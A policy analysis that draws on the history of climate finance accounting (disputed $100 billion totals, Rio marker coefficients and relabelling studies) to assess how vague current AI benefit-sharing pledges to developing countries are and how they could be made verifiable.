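# Designing verifiable AI benefit-sharing commitments: lessons from climate finance accounting

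## How the climate finance promise led to disputed totals

A benefit-sharing commitment in AI is a promise to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or a share of the money AI earns, together with rules for counting what is given. Governments, companies and the United Nations are now making such promises to developing countries, mostly without the rules. Climate finance, the money that richer countries provide or attract to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate, began the same way. In 2009 the providers promised a sum, and they decided later, largely among themselves, what would count towards it. The totals are still disputed seventeen years after the promise. *COP29* (Gabbatiss, Deleja-Hotko et al., 2024), a survey of climate finance accounting for the news site Carbon Brief, reports an official figure of $115.9 billion for 2022. It also reports that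 the charity Oxfam, which counts loans mainly by the subsidy in them, put the providers' real effort that year at $28 billion to $35 billion.

### A number without a definition

Developed countries made the promise in December 2009 at the Copenhagen summit (COP15), the fifteenth annual conference of the countries that belong to the UN's climate treaty, the UNFCCC. In the *Copenhagen Accord* they committed to "mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020. A handful of leaders brokered the accord on the last day. Delegates then took almost another full day to find a procedural way round a few governments' objections, according to *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, an account by the American climate think tank C2ES. A formal UN decision in 2010 repeated the goal and allowed the money to come from "a wide variety of sources, public and private, bilateral and multilateral".

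In that wording, "mobilising" can mean paying, lending, or persuading a private investor to put money in. The parties did not set a baseline for measuring increases or agree on a method of measurement. They also did not say whether a loan counts in full or when a sum can be counted.

As a result, the first UN attempt at a total produced a wide range. In 2014 the Standing Committee on Finance, a UNFCCC body in which developing countries also have seats, estimated that between $40 billion and $175 billion a year flowed from developed to developing countries in 2010–12. The low end is less than half the goal, and the high end is far above it.

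### The vocabulary of aid

Most climate finance comes out of the aid budgets of a few rich states, so its accounts use the terms of aid statistics. Official development assistance (ODA) is aid as defined and counted by the Development Assistance Committee (DAC) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The DAC's members are the donor governments themselves, represented mainly by their development and foreign ministries. Some public money does not count as ODA because development is not its main purpose or because too little of it is a gift. Statisticians list that money separately as "other official flows", but governments can still report it as climate finance.

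Much of the money is lent. Gabbatiss and colleagues found that loans make up more than half of the finance that rich countries provide directly, and around three-quarters of what comes from multilateral development banks, which are lenders such as the World Bank that many governments own together. A concessional loan has a lower interest rate or a longer repayment period than the market would offer. Its value can defensibly be counted in two ways. Suppose a government lends $100 million and the repayments, discounted to today, are worth $70 million. The loan's face value is $100 million, while its grant equivalent, the part in effect given away, is $30 million.

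Support also passes through stages, and a total depends heavily on which stage is counted. A pledge is an announcement. An obligation is a signed agreement that binds the money to a named activity. Aid statisticians call this a "commitment", which can be confused with the promise as a whole. Disbursement happens when the provider pays out the money or switches on the service, and uptake happens when the recipient uses it. Support can stall at any stage, sometimes for years or permanently.

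### The clash of 2015

In 2015, five years before the deadline, there was still no agreed way to measure how much money had arrived. On 6 September, eighteen donor governments and the European Commission issued a joint statement giving their common understanding of what they would count. The governments of Peru and France, which held the outgoing and incoming presidencies of the UN talks, asked the OECD for a total in time for the Paris summit that December.

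Countries also disagreed about who should monitor climate finance. According to the chapter *The OECD and Climate Finance*, most OECD members wanted the OECD to do it, while most developing countries preferred UNFCCC bodies in which they had a seat. Member states set the OECD secretariat's budget and may comment on its drafts. Years earlier, the OECD had also cautioned that its aid data described how far donors were building environmental aims into their aid and were not designed to measure progress on pledges.

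The secretariat prepared its estimate in a few months with Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, using the donors' new common method as far as the data allowed. OECD's *Climate Finance in 2013-14 and the USD 100 billion goal* (2015), published on 7 October, put the total at $52.2 billion for 2013 and $61.8 billion for 2014, an average of $57.0 billion. Of that average, $22.8 billion was bilateral, meaning it went directly from one government to another country, $15.5 billion came through the development banks, and $2.1 billion came from the multilateral funds created specially for climate. Another $14.7 billion was private investment that public money had supposedly attracted. The OECD's Secretary-General declared the donors "more than halfway there in terms of finance".

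The report was more open about its limits than that remark suggests. It labelled the estimates preliminary and warned that public money had not necessarily brought in the private money invested alongside it. Even the donors disagreed about what to count. The total left out coal projects, although Japan and Australia thought efficient coal plants should be included. Japan had put $3.2 billion into such plants over the two years.

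Critics needed little time. Within about two weeks developing countries were alleging creative accounting and "green-washing", as Sethi reported in *Developing countries irked by report saying climate change funds delivered* (2015). The most detailed reply came from Delhi on 27 November, in a discussion paper, the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Climate Change Finance, Analysis of a Recent OECD Report*. The ministry's staff made four objections:

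- Only money that has crossed a border should count, and the OECD had counted obligations.
- The money should be "new and additional", and the OECD had not tried to measure whether it was.
- Aid agencies and banks had labelled their own projects as climate-related, with every incentive to label too many.
- Loans should enter at grant equivalent and not at face value.

The ministry countered the OECD's $57 billion with a figure of $2.2 billion, about 26 times smaller. The ratio became well known but is easy to misread. The $2.2 billion is the total that 17 special climate funds had paid out from their creation to June 2015. The ministry chose those funds as a stand-in for "new and additional" money because governments had set them up for climate purposes. The figure does not account for the objections about labels and loans. The table tracks the funds' money from stage to stage.

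| Money in the 17 funds, from their creation to June 2015 | Amount | OECD's yearly average divided by this amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $32 billion | 1.8 |
| Deposited | $17 billion | 3.4 |
| Bound to projects (obligation) | $14 billion | 4.1 |
| Paid out (disbursement) | $2.2 billion | 26 |

Two choices produced the gap. Counting only the special funds makes the total about four times smaller, and counting only money already paid out makes it about six times smaller again. The $57 billion is also one year's flow, while the $2.2 billion built up over the lives of the funds. The average yearly payment would be smaller still, so by the ministry's own rules the 26-fold gap is an underestimate.

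Counting only disbursements was fair, since recipients cannot spend money that has only been committed. Counting only special funds is much harder to defend. It excludes every bilateral grant and development bank loan because some of them might have been provided anyway, which amounts to assuming that all of them would have been.

The ministry also tried to correct the OECD's total of $62 billion for 2014. It first halved the total to $31 billion to account for over-labelling. Converting loans to their grant equivalent reduced the figure to $5.2 billion, and removing aid diverted from other purposes reduced it to $3 billion. A final adjustment for slow payment left less than $1 billion.

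These steps vary in quality. There is some evidence for the halving. Ministry staff searched World Bank project titles and summaries for words such as "drought" and "solar", and could connect only $3.4 billion of the bank's reported $9.4 billion with climate, or $0.6 billion on a strict reading. This check is rough, because a keyword search will miss a climate component inside a broader project. The paper gives results for the next two steps without a calculation. The last step looks mistaken, because it spreads one year's agreements over the five to seven years that projects usually take but leaves out payments due in the same year on earlier agreements. In a steady programme, the amount paid out each year is close to the amount signed.

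The paper carried a disclaimer that its views were not necessarily those of the Indian government, but negotiators still used the $2.2 billion figure. On 9 December, in the final days of the Paris talks, Brazil, South Africa, India and China jointly questioned the OECD's claims and asked for a transparent way of accounting for the money, according to Dutta (2015), in *India, BASIC nations question OECD's climate finance claims*. Neither side had a measured figure for the money paid out through all channels in a single year, which would have been the most informative figure for recipients.

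### From $100 billion to $300 billion

The OECD has continued to publish tallies at the donor countries' request. By its count, donors missed the goal in 2020, the original deadline, and again in 2021. Governments had extended the goal to 2025. The total first passed $100 billion in 2022, when it reached $115.9 billion. It rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, the figure Thwaites (2026) cites in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*. A final report, covering 2025, is due in 2027.

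The OECD's headline total grew by $3.9 billion between 2023 and 2024, but mobilised private finance grew by $7.6 billion, to $30.5 billion, so everything else in the total shrank by about $3.7 billion. A reader who thinks private investment should not count would conclude from the same data that support fell in 2024. Support for low-income countries also fell, from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024, while the headline total rose by more than $20 billion.

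At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, governments agreed on a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", a phrase that leaves open who else must contribute. The UNFCCC decision also calls on "all actors" to increase finance from all sources to $1.3 trillion a year by the same date. Its description of eligible sources repeats the 2010 formula almost word for word.

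The new goal covers 2026 to 2035, but the OECD notes that countries still need a sound framework for tracking the money. This is the second time the climate finance promise has taken effect before the means of measuring it were ready. The Standing Committee on Finance will publish the first progress report on the goal in 2028.

COP30, held in Belém in November 2025, set up a two-year work programme on climate finance. Developing countries had wanted it to cover only Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges developed countries to provide finance, but the agreed programme covers all of Article 9, including voluntary contributions by others. The conference also adopted a goal of tripling adaptation finance without specifying a baseline. Some countries assume a baseline of $40 billion, the level of an earlier target, which would make the new target $120 billion. At Antalya a year later,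 the G77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, complained of "a goal without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking" (quoted in Hong 2026, *Parties clash over adaptation finance re*).

The Antalya conference, COP31, ran from 9 to 22 November 2026 and settled little of this. On 19 November, in the final week, the presidency replaced an 11-page finance text, which had 123 sets of square brackets marking unagreed wording, with two pages that dealt only with process. According to Carbon Brief's *NEW: Slimmed-down climate finance text lands* (2026), the new text dropped developing countries' proposals for sharing the burden among developed countries, developed countries' proposals for expanding the group of contributors, and the $120 billion.

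The conference's final decision continues the work programme through 2027 and 2028. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, describes the decision for the advocacy group Third World Network, which considers it a win for developing countries. Two co-chairs, one from each side, will collect submissions, hold workshops and write yearly reports for the conferences of November 2027 and November 2028. The deliberations are to be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive", and they may not prejudge how countries carry out the $300 billion goal. The programme may produce a definition, but the mandate does not require one.

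The summit's broader political statement, the "Antalya pact", failed altogether. Under an early draft, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), all countries would have welcomed the news that donors had passed the $100 billion mark three years in a row "by a growing margin".

Public pledges of climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Gabbatiss (2026) in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*. A government whose budget is shrinking while its target grows has an incentive to count its contributions more generously.

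### Accounting games

Britain had been one of the stricter countries in reporting climate finance, but in 2023 its government loosened the counting method. An independent audit found that the change added £1.7 billion ($2.2 billion) to projected spending without any new funds.

This is an accounting game, meaning a choice of rule, label or valuation that raises reported support without raising the support given. It differs from fraud, which requires a false statement or a broken rule, such as a bill for a project that does not exist. The British change broke no rule, because UN reporting requirements let each government choose its method. There was also a reasonable argument for the change, since it brought Britain closer to the practice of other donors. An accounting game does not require bad faith either. The Indian ministry described the mechanism as a "principal-agent" problem, in which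 officials who label their own projects, and whose budgets depend on the result, will tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour.

Accounting games also need a different remedy from fraud. An auditor catches fraud by comparing the books with the rules, but in an accounting game the books follow the rules. An audit can therefore reveal the £1.7 billion, but no UN rule obliges the government to remove it from its total. The remedy is to have better rules in place before the counting starts.

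A promise to share AI raises the same three questions as the 2009 climate finance promise: what counts, who pays, and how anyone checks delivery. AI contributions may be even easier to overstate, because much of the support is not money. A company might give a health ministry a year's access to a model and report the list price, although serving one more customer costs it far less. If a government subsidises that access and a development bank lends the ministry money for computers, the company, the government and the bank can each report the whole project as their own contribution. The ministry's staff may also rarely log in, and only the company would have the usage records to show this.

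## What has been promised to developing countries on AI

Free use of a model, as in the health ministry's case, is only one thing that a promise to share AI can mean. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort the possibilities by what changes hands:

- Resources are the inputs for building AI: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model.
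- Access is the use of finished systems, through an app, through an interface that lets other software call the model (an API), or through a model that anyone can download.
- Proceeds are money that AI earns, such as a slice of company profits or tax revenue. A country might receive them as cash, as shares in AI companies or through a development fund.

The main promises so far mostly concern resources.

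People also call for benefit sharing for different reasons. Dennis and colleagues find that some want faster growth and development in poorer countries. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, meaning the ability to shape AI themselves instead of depending on foreign systems. Governments of the leading AI states may have geopolitical aims, such as gaining markets for their companies, partners against a rival, or other countries' cooperation on safety rules in return for access.

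These motives would lead people to count different things as benefit sharing. Someone who cares about self-determination would count a computing centre that the recipient runs, but might give little credit for access that a foreign company can switch off. A government seeking influence could find that dependence useful, and could also count ordinary exports as sharing, because they spread AI too. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or social benefits, which could include exports. That broad definition suits a survey of the field, but a commitment needs a narrower one.

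### The United Nations' proposed fund

In September 2024, 193 countries adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology. In it, they asked the UN Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity. UN officials track the request on a web page, *Objective 5.9*. They list the submission of a report as a milestone, which didn't require any country to pay, and mark it "Completed".

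In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres submitted the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). He proposed a Global Fund for AI, a platform for funders to coordinate their work, and a service to match in-kind donations with countries that could use them.

The fund would give every country a minimum of AI capacity: some skills, computing power, data and models, a national strategy, and a part in international work on AI. Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 ("AI developers"). He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. That is a modest sum, since an equal split among the 92 countries the UN counts as vulnerable (because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands) would give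 each one $11 million to $33 million in total.

It would be hard to tell whether the fund had worked. Guterres describes a tier 1 country as one that "often" has a national AI strategy, with basic computing equipment in universities or government institutions and a "small but growing" pool of specialists. He sets no threshold for any of these, so a country that wrote a strategy and bought a few servers could arguably claim to have moved up.

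The plans for reporting are better, though uneven. Guterres recommended independent evaluations, open data and a yearly public report on results. Contributions and decisions would be public, but the fund would report its spending only in aggregate, so outsiders might struggle to see how much each country had received.

The report relies for funding on voluntary gifts from governments and foundations, along with some more inventive sources. For example, large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of such transactions. This is the closest any of the main proposals comes to sharing proceeds, although the donation would depend on turnover rather than on what AI earns.

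Another option is a bond modelled on those that finance Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by the pledges, and Gavi can spend the investors' money immediately. If AI donors copied the arrangement in full, their promises would be legally binding from the start.

Other parts of the plan would make it easy to overstate contributions. Under the matching service, companies could provide computing credits or training "at cost or below market rates" in exchange for access to new markets and talent. A company that sold its services at cost to win customers would therefore appear as a contributor. Valuing donated computing is a separate problem. In the report, "financing" covers grants, loans, guarantees and equity, and Guterres suggests that development banks could add loans to the fund's own money.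 A later total for "AI financing" could easily count loans and grants as equal.

The report's evidence for gifts in kind also calls for caution. UN officials write that over 87% of the graduates of a German training course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure doesn't show how much the training contributed, because a national strategy takes the work of a whole government, and some governments may have sent officials on the course because they were already writing one.

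In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Guterres called for the fund again and set the target at the top of the earlier range. "Our target is 3 billion US dollars," he said, according to UN India, adding that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. According to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), the fund is meant to help developing countries gain better access to AI.

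The proposed Global Fund on AI seems to have made little progress since. In July the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish it (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). Later that month Guterres told an audience in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). He reported more progress on a separate network of training centres, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated sites. On 23 November the UN's news service still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). No contributions to it have come to light, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

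### Geneva and Bridgetown

Two UN meetings in 2026 discussed AI capacity without committing money to it. The first was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

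The two diplomats who chaired the meeting concluded that AI would bring benefits provided "that capacity, not access alone, is built", according to the abstract of their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They called sustained investment essential. On this view, a free subscription to a foreign model is at most part of what developing countries need, which matters for any later accounting. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the dialogue cannot produce binding outputs, and that governments do not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

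The second meeting was a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome but expected pledges, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit ended with a "Call to Action" urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, to give countries a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sums for either.

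In the run-up to Bridgetown, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A pledge to increase the number in low-income countries to a stated total by a stated year would be concrete and easy to check.

### Development support and commercial investment

Outside the UN, the sums are larger and mix two kinds of money. *Financing the AI Triad*, a University of Oxford white paper (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), separates them in a footnote. The first is development-oriented funding: aid, development bank finance, and gifts from foundations or companies that are earmarked for AI capacity in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The second is commercial capital spending on AI infrastructure. A company that builds a data centre in Jakarta owns it and charges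 for its use. The country may gain a great deal, but the data centre is an investment, not a gift, whether or not the company would have built there anyway.

Even people who know the difference between investment and support sometimes list them together. Velasco and colleagues' survey of "recent commitments" includes Microsoft's investments of $300 million in South Africa, $1.7 billion in Indonesia and $1.3 billion in Mexico, alongside $37 million from Google to support AI in Africa. Microsoft's investments total $3.3 billion, which is 89 times Google's sum and more than Guterres wants for the whole Global Fund. Similarly, the UN report's section on existing finance for AI capacity-building cites the European Union's €200 billion investment programme, which is for AI in Europe. UN officials do add that much of the announced money has a national or regional focus. Neither document adds its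 figures together, but a reader could do so without noticing that they cover different things.

Several promises do belong on the development side. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a coalition of governments, foundations and technology companies launched Current AI with an initial $400 million to support open datasets, software and infrastructure. Velasco and colleagues call the sum an endowment. If it is strictly an endowment, Current AI will spend only the returns, which at 5% would be $20 million a year. The results are also meant for everyone, so only part of the benefit will go to developing countries.

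The largest figure is $60 billion, for an Africa AI Fund discussed at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. Velasco and colleagues write that African leaders "proposed" the fund, but according to the UN report they resolved to establish it, which would at least commit them to act. UN officials observe that in several cases, which they do not name, those announcing money had not clearly identified where it would come from. They also point out that even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from any recent announcement.

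Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced a much smaller project around the same time. They pledged $7.5 million for a centre in Rwanda that will help spread AI applications in health care, farming and education.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. According to UNDP (2026), the two organisations will study each country's opportunities, prepare projects until they are ready for finance, and bring investors together. This is a looser arrangement than the $10 billion fund the name suggests. They say that "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for a decade can contribute to 25 million jobs and to a projected $1 trillion increase in Africa's GDP. The $10 billion total comes to $400 per job, so most of the jobs would have to come from something other than this money.

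UNDP's October press release gives no sum from either sponsor. It says the capital "already exists" among governments, development finance institutions and private investors and needs a shared focus. Coordinating that capital can be useful, but if it already exists, the sponsors could reach $1 billion a year by listing projects that others were going to finance anyway. The release has no baseline, so there would be no way to tell additional finance from finance that was already planned.

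### Chinese and American programmes

China's main offer is a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation, while Tanner and colleagues regard it as part of an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. China's economic planning agency also released a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing. Tanner and colleagues give no budget for the organisation or the plan. The number of signatories is a measure of diplomatic support and can't be used to estimate how much computing or training a member will receive.

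American programmes are more openly about trade and security. Under Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, the State Department invited applications in July 2026 for three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million. The money will pay for a digital platform that speeds up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs. Panama may benefit, but reporting a customs project as shared AI would be an exaggeration. The money is not new, because the department repurposed it from a fund that Congress had created under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry.

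The US government also promotes exports of American AI systems. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials have defended access to these systems as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. A sale at the market price is trade, so if the government subsidises a sale, only the subsidy could reasonably count as support.

### What the promises specify

The table lists who would pay, in what form and over what period, and who would report on it. "None given" means the promiser's own document does not specify the detail. "Not checked" means the founding documents might specify it.

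| Promise | Amount | Payer | Instrument | Period | Baseline | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI (proposed) | $3 billion target; no contributions found | Governments and foundations, unnamed | Mainly grants | Two to four years | None given | The fund, yearly |
| Current AI | $400 million initially | Coalition of governments, foundations and companies | Endowment | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
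| Africa AI Fund (proposed) | $60 billion | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| AI 10 Billion | $1 billion a year | Open invitation; no sum from the sponsors in the October release | Public and private capital | Ten years | None given in the release | None given in the release |
| AI centre in Rwanda | $7.5 million | Rwanda and the Gates Foundation; shares not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
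| Google in Africa | $37 million | Google | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft in South Africa, Indonesia and Mexico | $3.3 billion | Microsoft | Commercial investment | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not checked | Not checked | International body | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| US Pax Fund agreements | Three, of $1 million to $50 million | US State Department | Cooperative agreements | Not checked | Repurposed money | Not checked |
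| US AI export promotion | Not checked | Not checked | Trade promotion | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Adding the first seven rows, including all ten years of AI 10 Billion, gives a headline total of $76.7 billion for AI in developing countries. The three largest development schemes account for about $73 billion of that, but none has an identifiable funder yet. Another $3.3 billion is Microsoft's investment in its own business. The remaining $445 million, or 0.6% of the total, is development money with identifiable funders. That share could grow if the African fund's founding documents name contributors. The total may also count some money twice, since a single project in Kenya could belong to both the African fund and AI 10 Billion.

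### Promises too vague to be broken

Most of the large AI promises are too vague to be broken, because nothing that happens by any date would show that the promiser had failed. Even the 2009 climate promise, which donors missed at first, could be broken because it specified an amount, a deadline and a group of countries that owed the money.

Company mission statements are the clearest examples of promises that cannot be broken. OpenAI's charter begins with "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind's mission includes ensuring that AI "benefits everyone". Neither phrase gives an amount or a date, so a company can fulfil it by releasing a free app. The Geneva summary and the Bridgetown call cannot be broken either, because they urge others to invest but commit nobody.

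The Global Fund for AI is different, since it has an amount and a purpose. But no government is known to have promised it money, so if it fails, none will have broken a promise. This is normal for a proposal, and it would be unfair to blame Guterres for not having donors before the fund exists. The $3 billion should therefore be left out of any total of promised support, and on present evidence so should the $60 billion.

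The one testable statement in AI 10 Billion is the sponsors' plan to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. They would still need to define what counts as reaching a country, because the work in each one begins with a study, and completing twenty studies would be a much smaller achievement than financing projects in twenty countries. The $1 billion a year is much harder to test, since "orchestrating" could mean anything from signing a loan to hosting a meeting.

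The small pledges are the easiest to verify as aid commitments. If the $7.5 million never reaches the centre in Rwanda, journalists there will know which two organisations to ask. Google's $37 million also has a named payer, although a reader would need to know what period it covers and whether it includes donated services valued at list price. Anyone could also compare Microsoft's spending with its announced investments, but a shortfall would be a change of business plan and would not deprive any developing country of promised aid.

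## Deciding which activities count

Naming a payer and a deadline in a pledge does not settle which activities the payer may count towards it. Most climate donors decide this by giving each project a label from the aid statistics, then counting a percentage of its funding that they choose themselves.

### From a project to a reported sum

Suppose a donor government plans to spend $10 million on rural clinics in a region where floods are getting worse. In most donor countries, the official who designs the project makes the first decision on whether it is climate finance, according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* (2024), a study that draws on interviews with donor officials. The official gives the project a Rio marker, a tag named after the environmental treaties of the 1992 Rio summit. OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook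 for these officials, defines three scores:

- 2 ("principal") means that the donor would not have funded the project without its climate aim.
- 1 ("significant") means that the project has other main aims, but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with climate as well.
- 0 means that the official examined the project and found no real climate aim.

A project that nobody has examined gets no score.

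The marker depends on a project's written purpose, not its results. In the OECD's example, a project to help a health system treat diseases spread by water and insects does not qualify, but one to help it cope with an increase in those diseases caused by climate change does. Both projects could pay for the same clinics and medicines. Officials must also include specific measures, and token gestures such as greening a school's roof during a refit should score 0. Even so, an official can do much of what is needed to raise a project's score from 0 to 1 by rewriting the project document.

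A review team usually checks the score. The marker applies to the whole project, so it has no amount attached. The donor multiplies the project's cost by a coefficient to get the sum it reports to the UN. Thirty DAC members described their methods for 2021–22 in OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024). Twenty of them mainly use fixed coefficients, and all of those count a principal project in full except Switzerland, which counts 85%. For a secondary objective, the coefficients range from 30% to 100%. The table applies these coefficients to the clinics.

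| Donors | Coefficient for a secondary objective | Reported from the $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, New Zealand (most projects) | 30% | $3 million |
| EU institutions, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | 40% | $4 million |
| Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland | 50% | $5 million |
| Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 100% | $10 million |

If the official raises the score from 1 to 2, nearly every donor in the table reports the full $10 million. Germany does so even at a score of 1 if the project has both cutting emissions and adapting to climate change as secondary aims.

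None of these coefficients measures what the project spends on climate. If protecting the clinics from floods costs $1 million, Canada overstates its climate spending threefold and Poland tenfold.

Donors that assess projects one by one tend to count lower shares. The French Development Agency's most common figures for secondary projects are 22% and 23%, and Finland's are 20% for adaptation and 10% for cutting emissions. The Netherlands normally counts 40%, but the individual shares it set for a few large programmes ranged from 1% to 27%. Dutch officials may have picked those programmes because 40% was plainly too much, and the French and Finnish figures are the most common shares, not averages. Still, these figures suggest that a flat rate of 40% or 50% is generous.

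### How much of the growth is relabelling

Aid with a secondary climate marker has grown tenfold since 2009, the year of the $100 billion promise, according to *Beyond creative accounting* (2026), a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Aid with a principal marker, which covers projects that exist because of climate change, grew by 179% by 2023, only slightly more than the 165% growth in aid with no climate aim. Most of the growth in climate aid was in the secondary category, which is easier to qualify for.

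Part of the rise is innocent, because donors used to label too little of their aid as climate-related. The amount they had not screened for climate aims fell from $37.4 billion in 2009 to $4.0 billion in 2021. In 2009, a project for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda" had no climate tag. Labelling can mean extra paperwork, and officials had little reason to do it before the promise.

Development Initiatives corrected for unscreened aid by assuming that it had the same mix of projects as screened aid. On that assumption, climate aid grew from $8.9 billion in 2009 to $24.1 billion in 2022, a little under threefold. Without the correction, it grew fivefold, from $4.5 billion to $22.4 billion.

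If donors undercounted climate finance in 2009, they may be labelling it accurately now, but they have added much less since the promise than they have reported. This matters because they had promised new money.

Standards have probably loosened as well. Development Initiatives trained a text model on the labels that Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office gave its projects in 2022, and used it to classify older projects. Of the projects the model classified as climate finance, the ministry had labelled 85% that way in 2022 but only 56% in 2011. The ministry's climate finance officially grew by 34% from 2016, but by only 7% after correcting for this change in labelling. The 7% is a rough estimate, because some of the change could reflect differences in how officials word project descriptions.

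### How many labels are wrong

No one can read every project description, so researchers have trained software to compare the descriptions with the projects' labels. In *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) trained a classifier on 1,500 projects they had sorted by hand, then ran it on 2.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2019. It found no apparent climate aim in about 32% of the projects with a principal marker, a label meant for projects that would not exist without such an aim.

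The classifier agreed with about 90% of the principal markers from Canada and Portugal, but with 38% of France's and 19% of Japan's. A disagreement can mean that the donor was wrong, the classifier was wrong, or the description was too short to show the activity's aim, so these figures are not error rates.

The classifier's total for spending on climate projects was 64% lower than the full value of all projects with either marker. The sums reported to the UN are inflated by less than this, because most donors report only part of the value of projects where climate is a secondary goal.

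A study of adaptation projects shows how much a project's classification depends on what the assessor reads. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, trained a classifier on 4,757 projects to which other researchers had assigned new markers based on short descriptions. The classifier matched those researchers' judgements about 90% of the time. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was only about 60% for projects with adaptation as a secondary objective, against 87% for those with it as a principal objective and 94% for those with no adaptation objective. Borst and colleagues then applied the classifier to 46,280 adaptation projects from France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, and it classified 75% of them as having too high a marker.

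Borst and colleagues adjusted the 75% using 117 other projects, which the charity CARE had given to experts who could read the detailed project documents. The experts thought the marker too high in only 22% of these projects, compared with 54% for the classifier. Borst and colleagues therefore multiplied the 75% by about 0.43, roughly the ratio of the experts' rate to the classifier's. This gave a best estimate of 32%, with a plausible range of 20% to 48%. The range is wide because the adjustment relies on only 117 projects. The estimate counts projects, not money, and includes principal markers that should have been secondary.

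This figure matches Toetzke and colleagues' 32% only by coincidence. Theirs is for principal markers on any kind of climate project, while this one is for either marker on adaptation projects. *Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Climate Finance Mobilization* (Gurresø and Jackson, 2025) cites it as the rate for all providers' climate finance, although the sample covers only five donors.

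No reader could classify some projects from their descriptions alone. In 2014 France used the same description for 36 different projects and marked half of them as principal and half as secondary.

### Cases

The best-known examples come from a 2023 Reuters investigation, which found luxury hotels, ice-cream shops and a coal plant among the projects that donors had reported as climate finance. According to Gabbatiss and colleagues, Reuters reviewed about 10% of donors' submissions and traced $3 billion to programmes that did little or nothing about climate change. Nothing suggests that the reviewed projects were a random sample, so multiplying that figure by ten would not give a reliable total. The coal plant is a more debatable case than the ice-cream shops, since donors disagreed about coal in 2015.

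In one of three cases UNCTAD describes, France appears to have reported €17.7 million of a €20 million loan for a pharmaceutical training institute near Casablanca as climate finance. The project has only secondary climate markers, and its brief description does not mention climate. The sum is also hard to reconcile with the methods France described to the OECD. The French Development Agency gives a principal marker to projects with a climate share of 50% or more, yet France counted 62% of this loan as finance for cutting emissions. Other French agencies count 40% of the funding for projects with secondary markers, which would be €8 million here. There may be a good explanation, but France has not published one.

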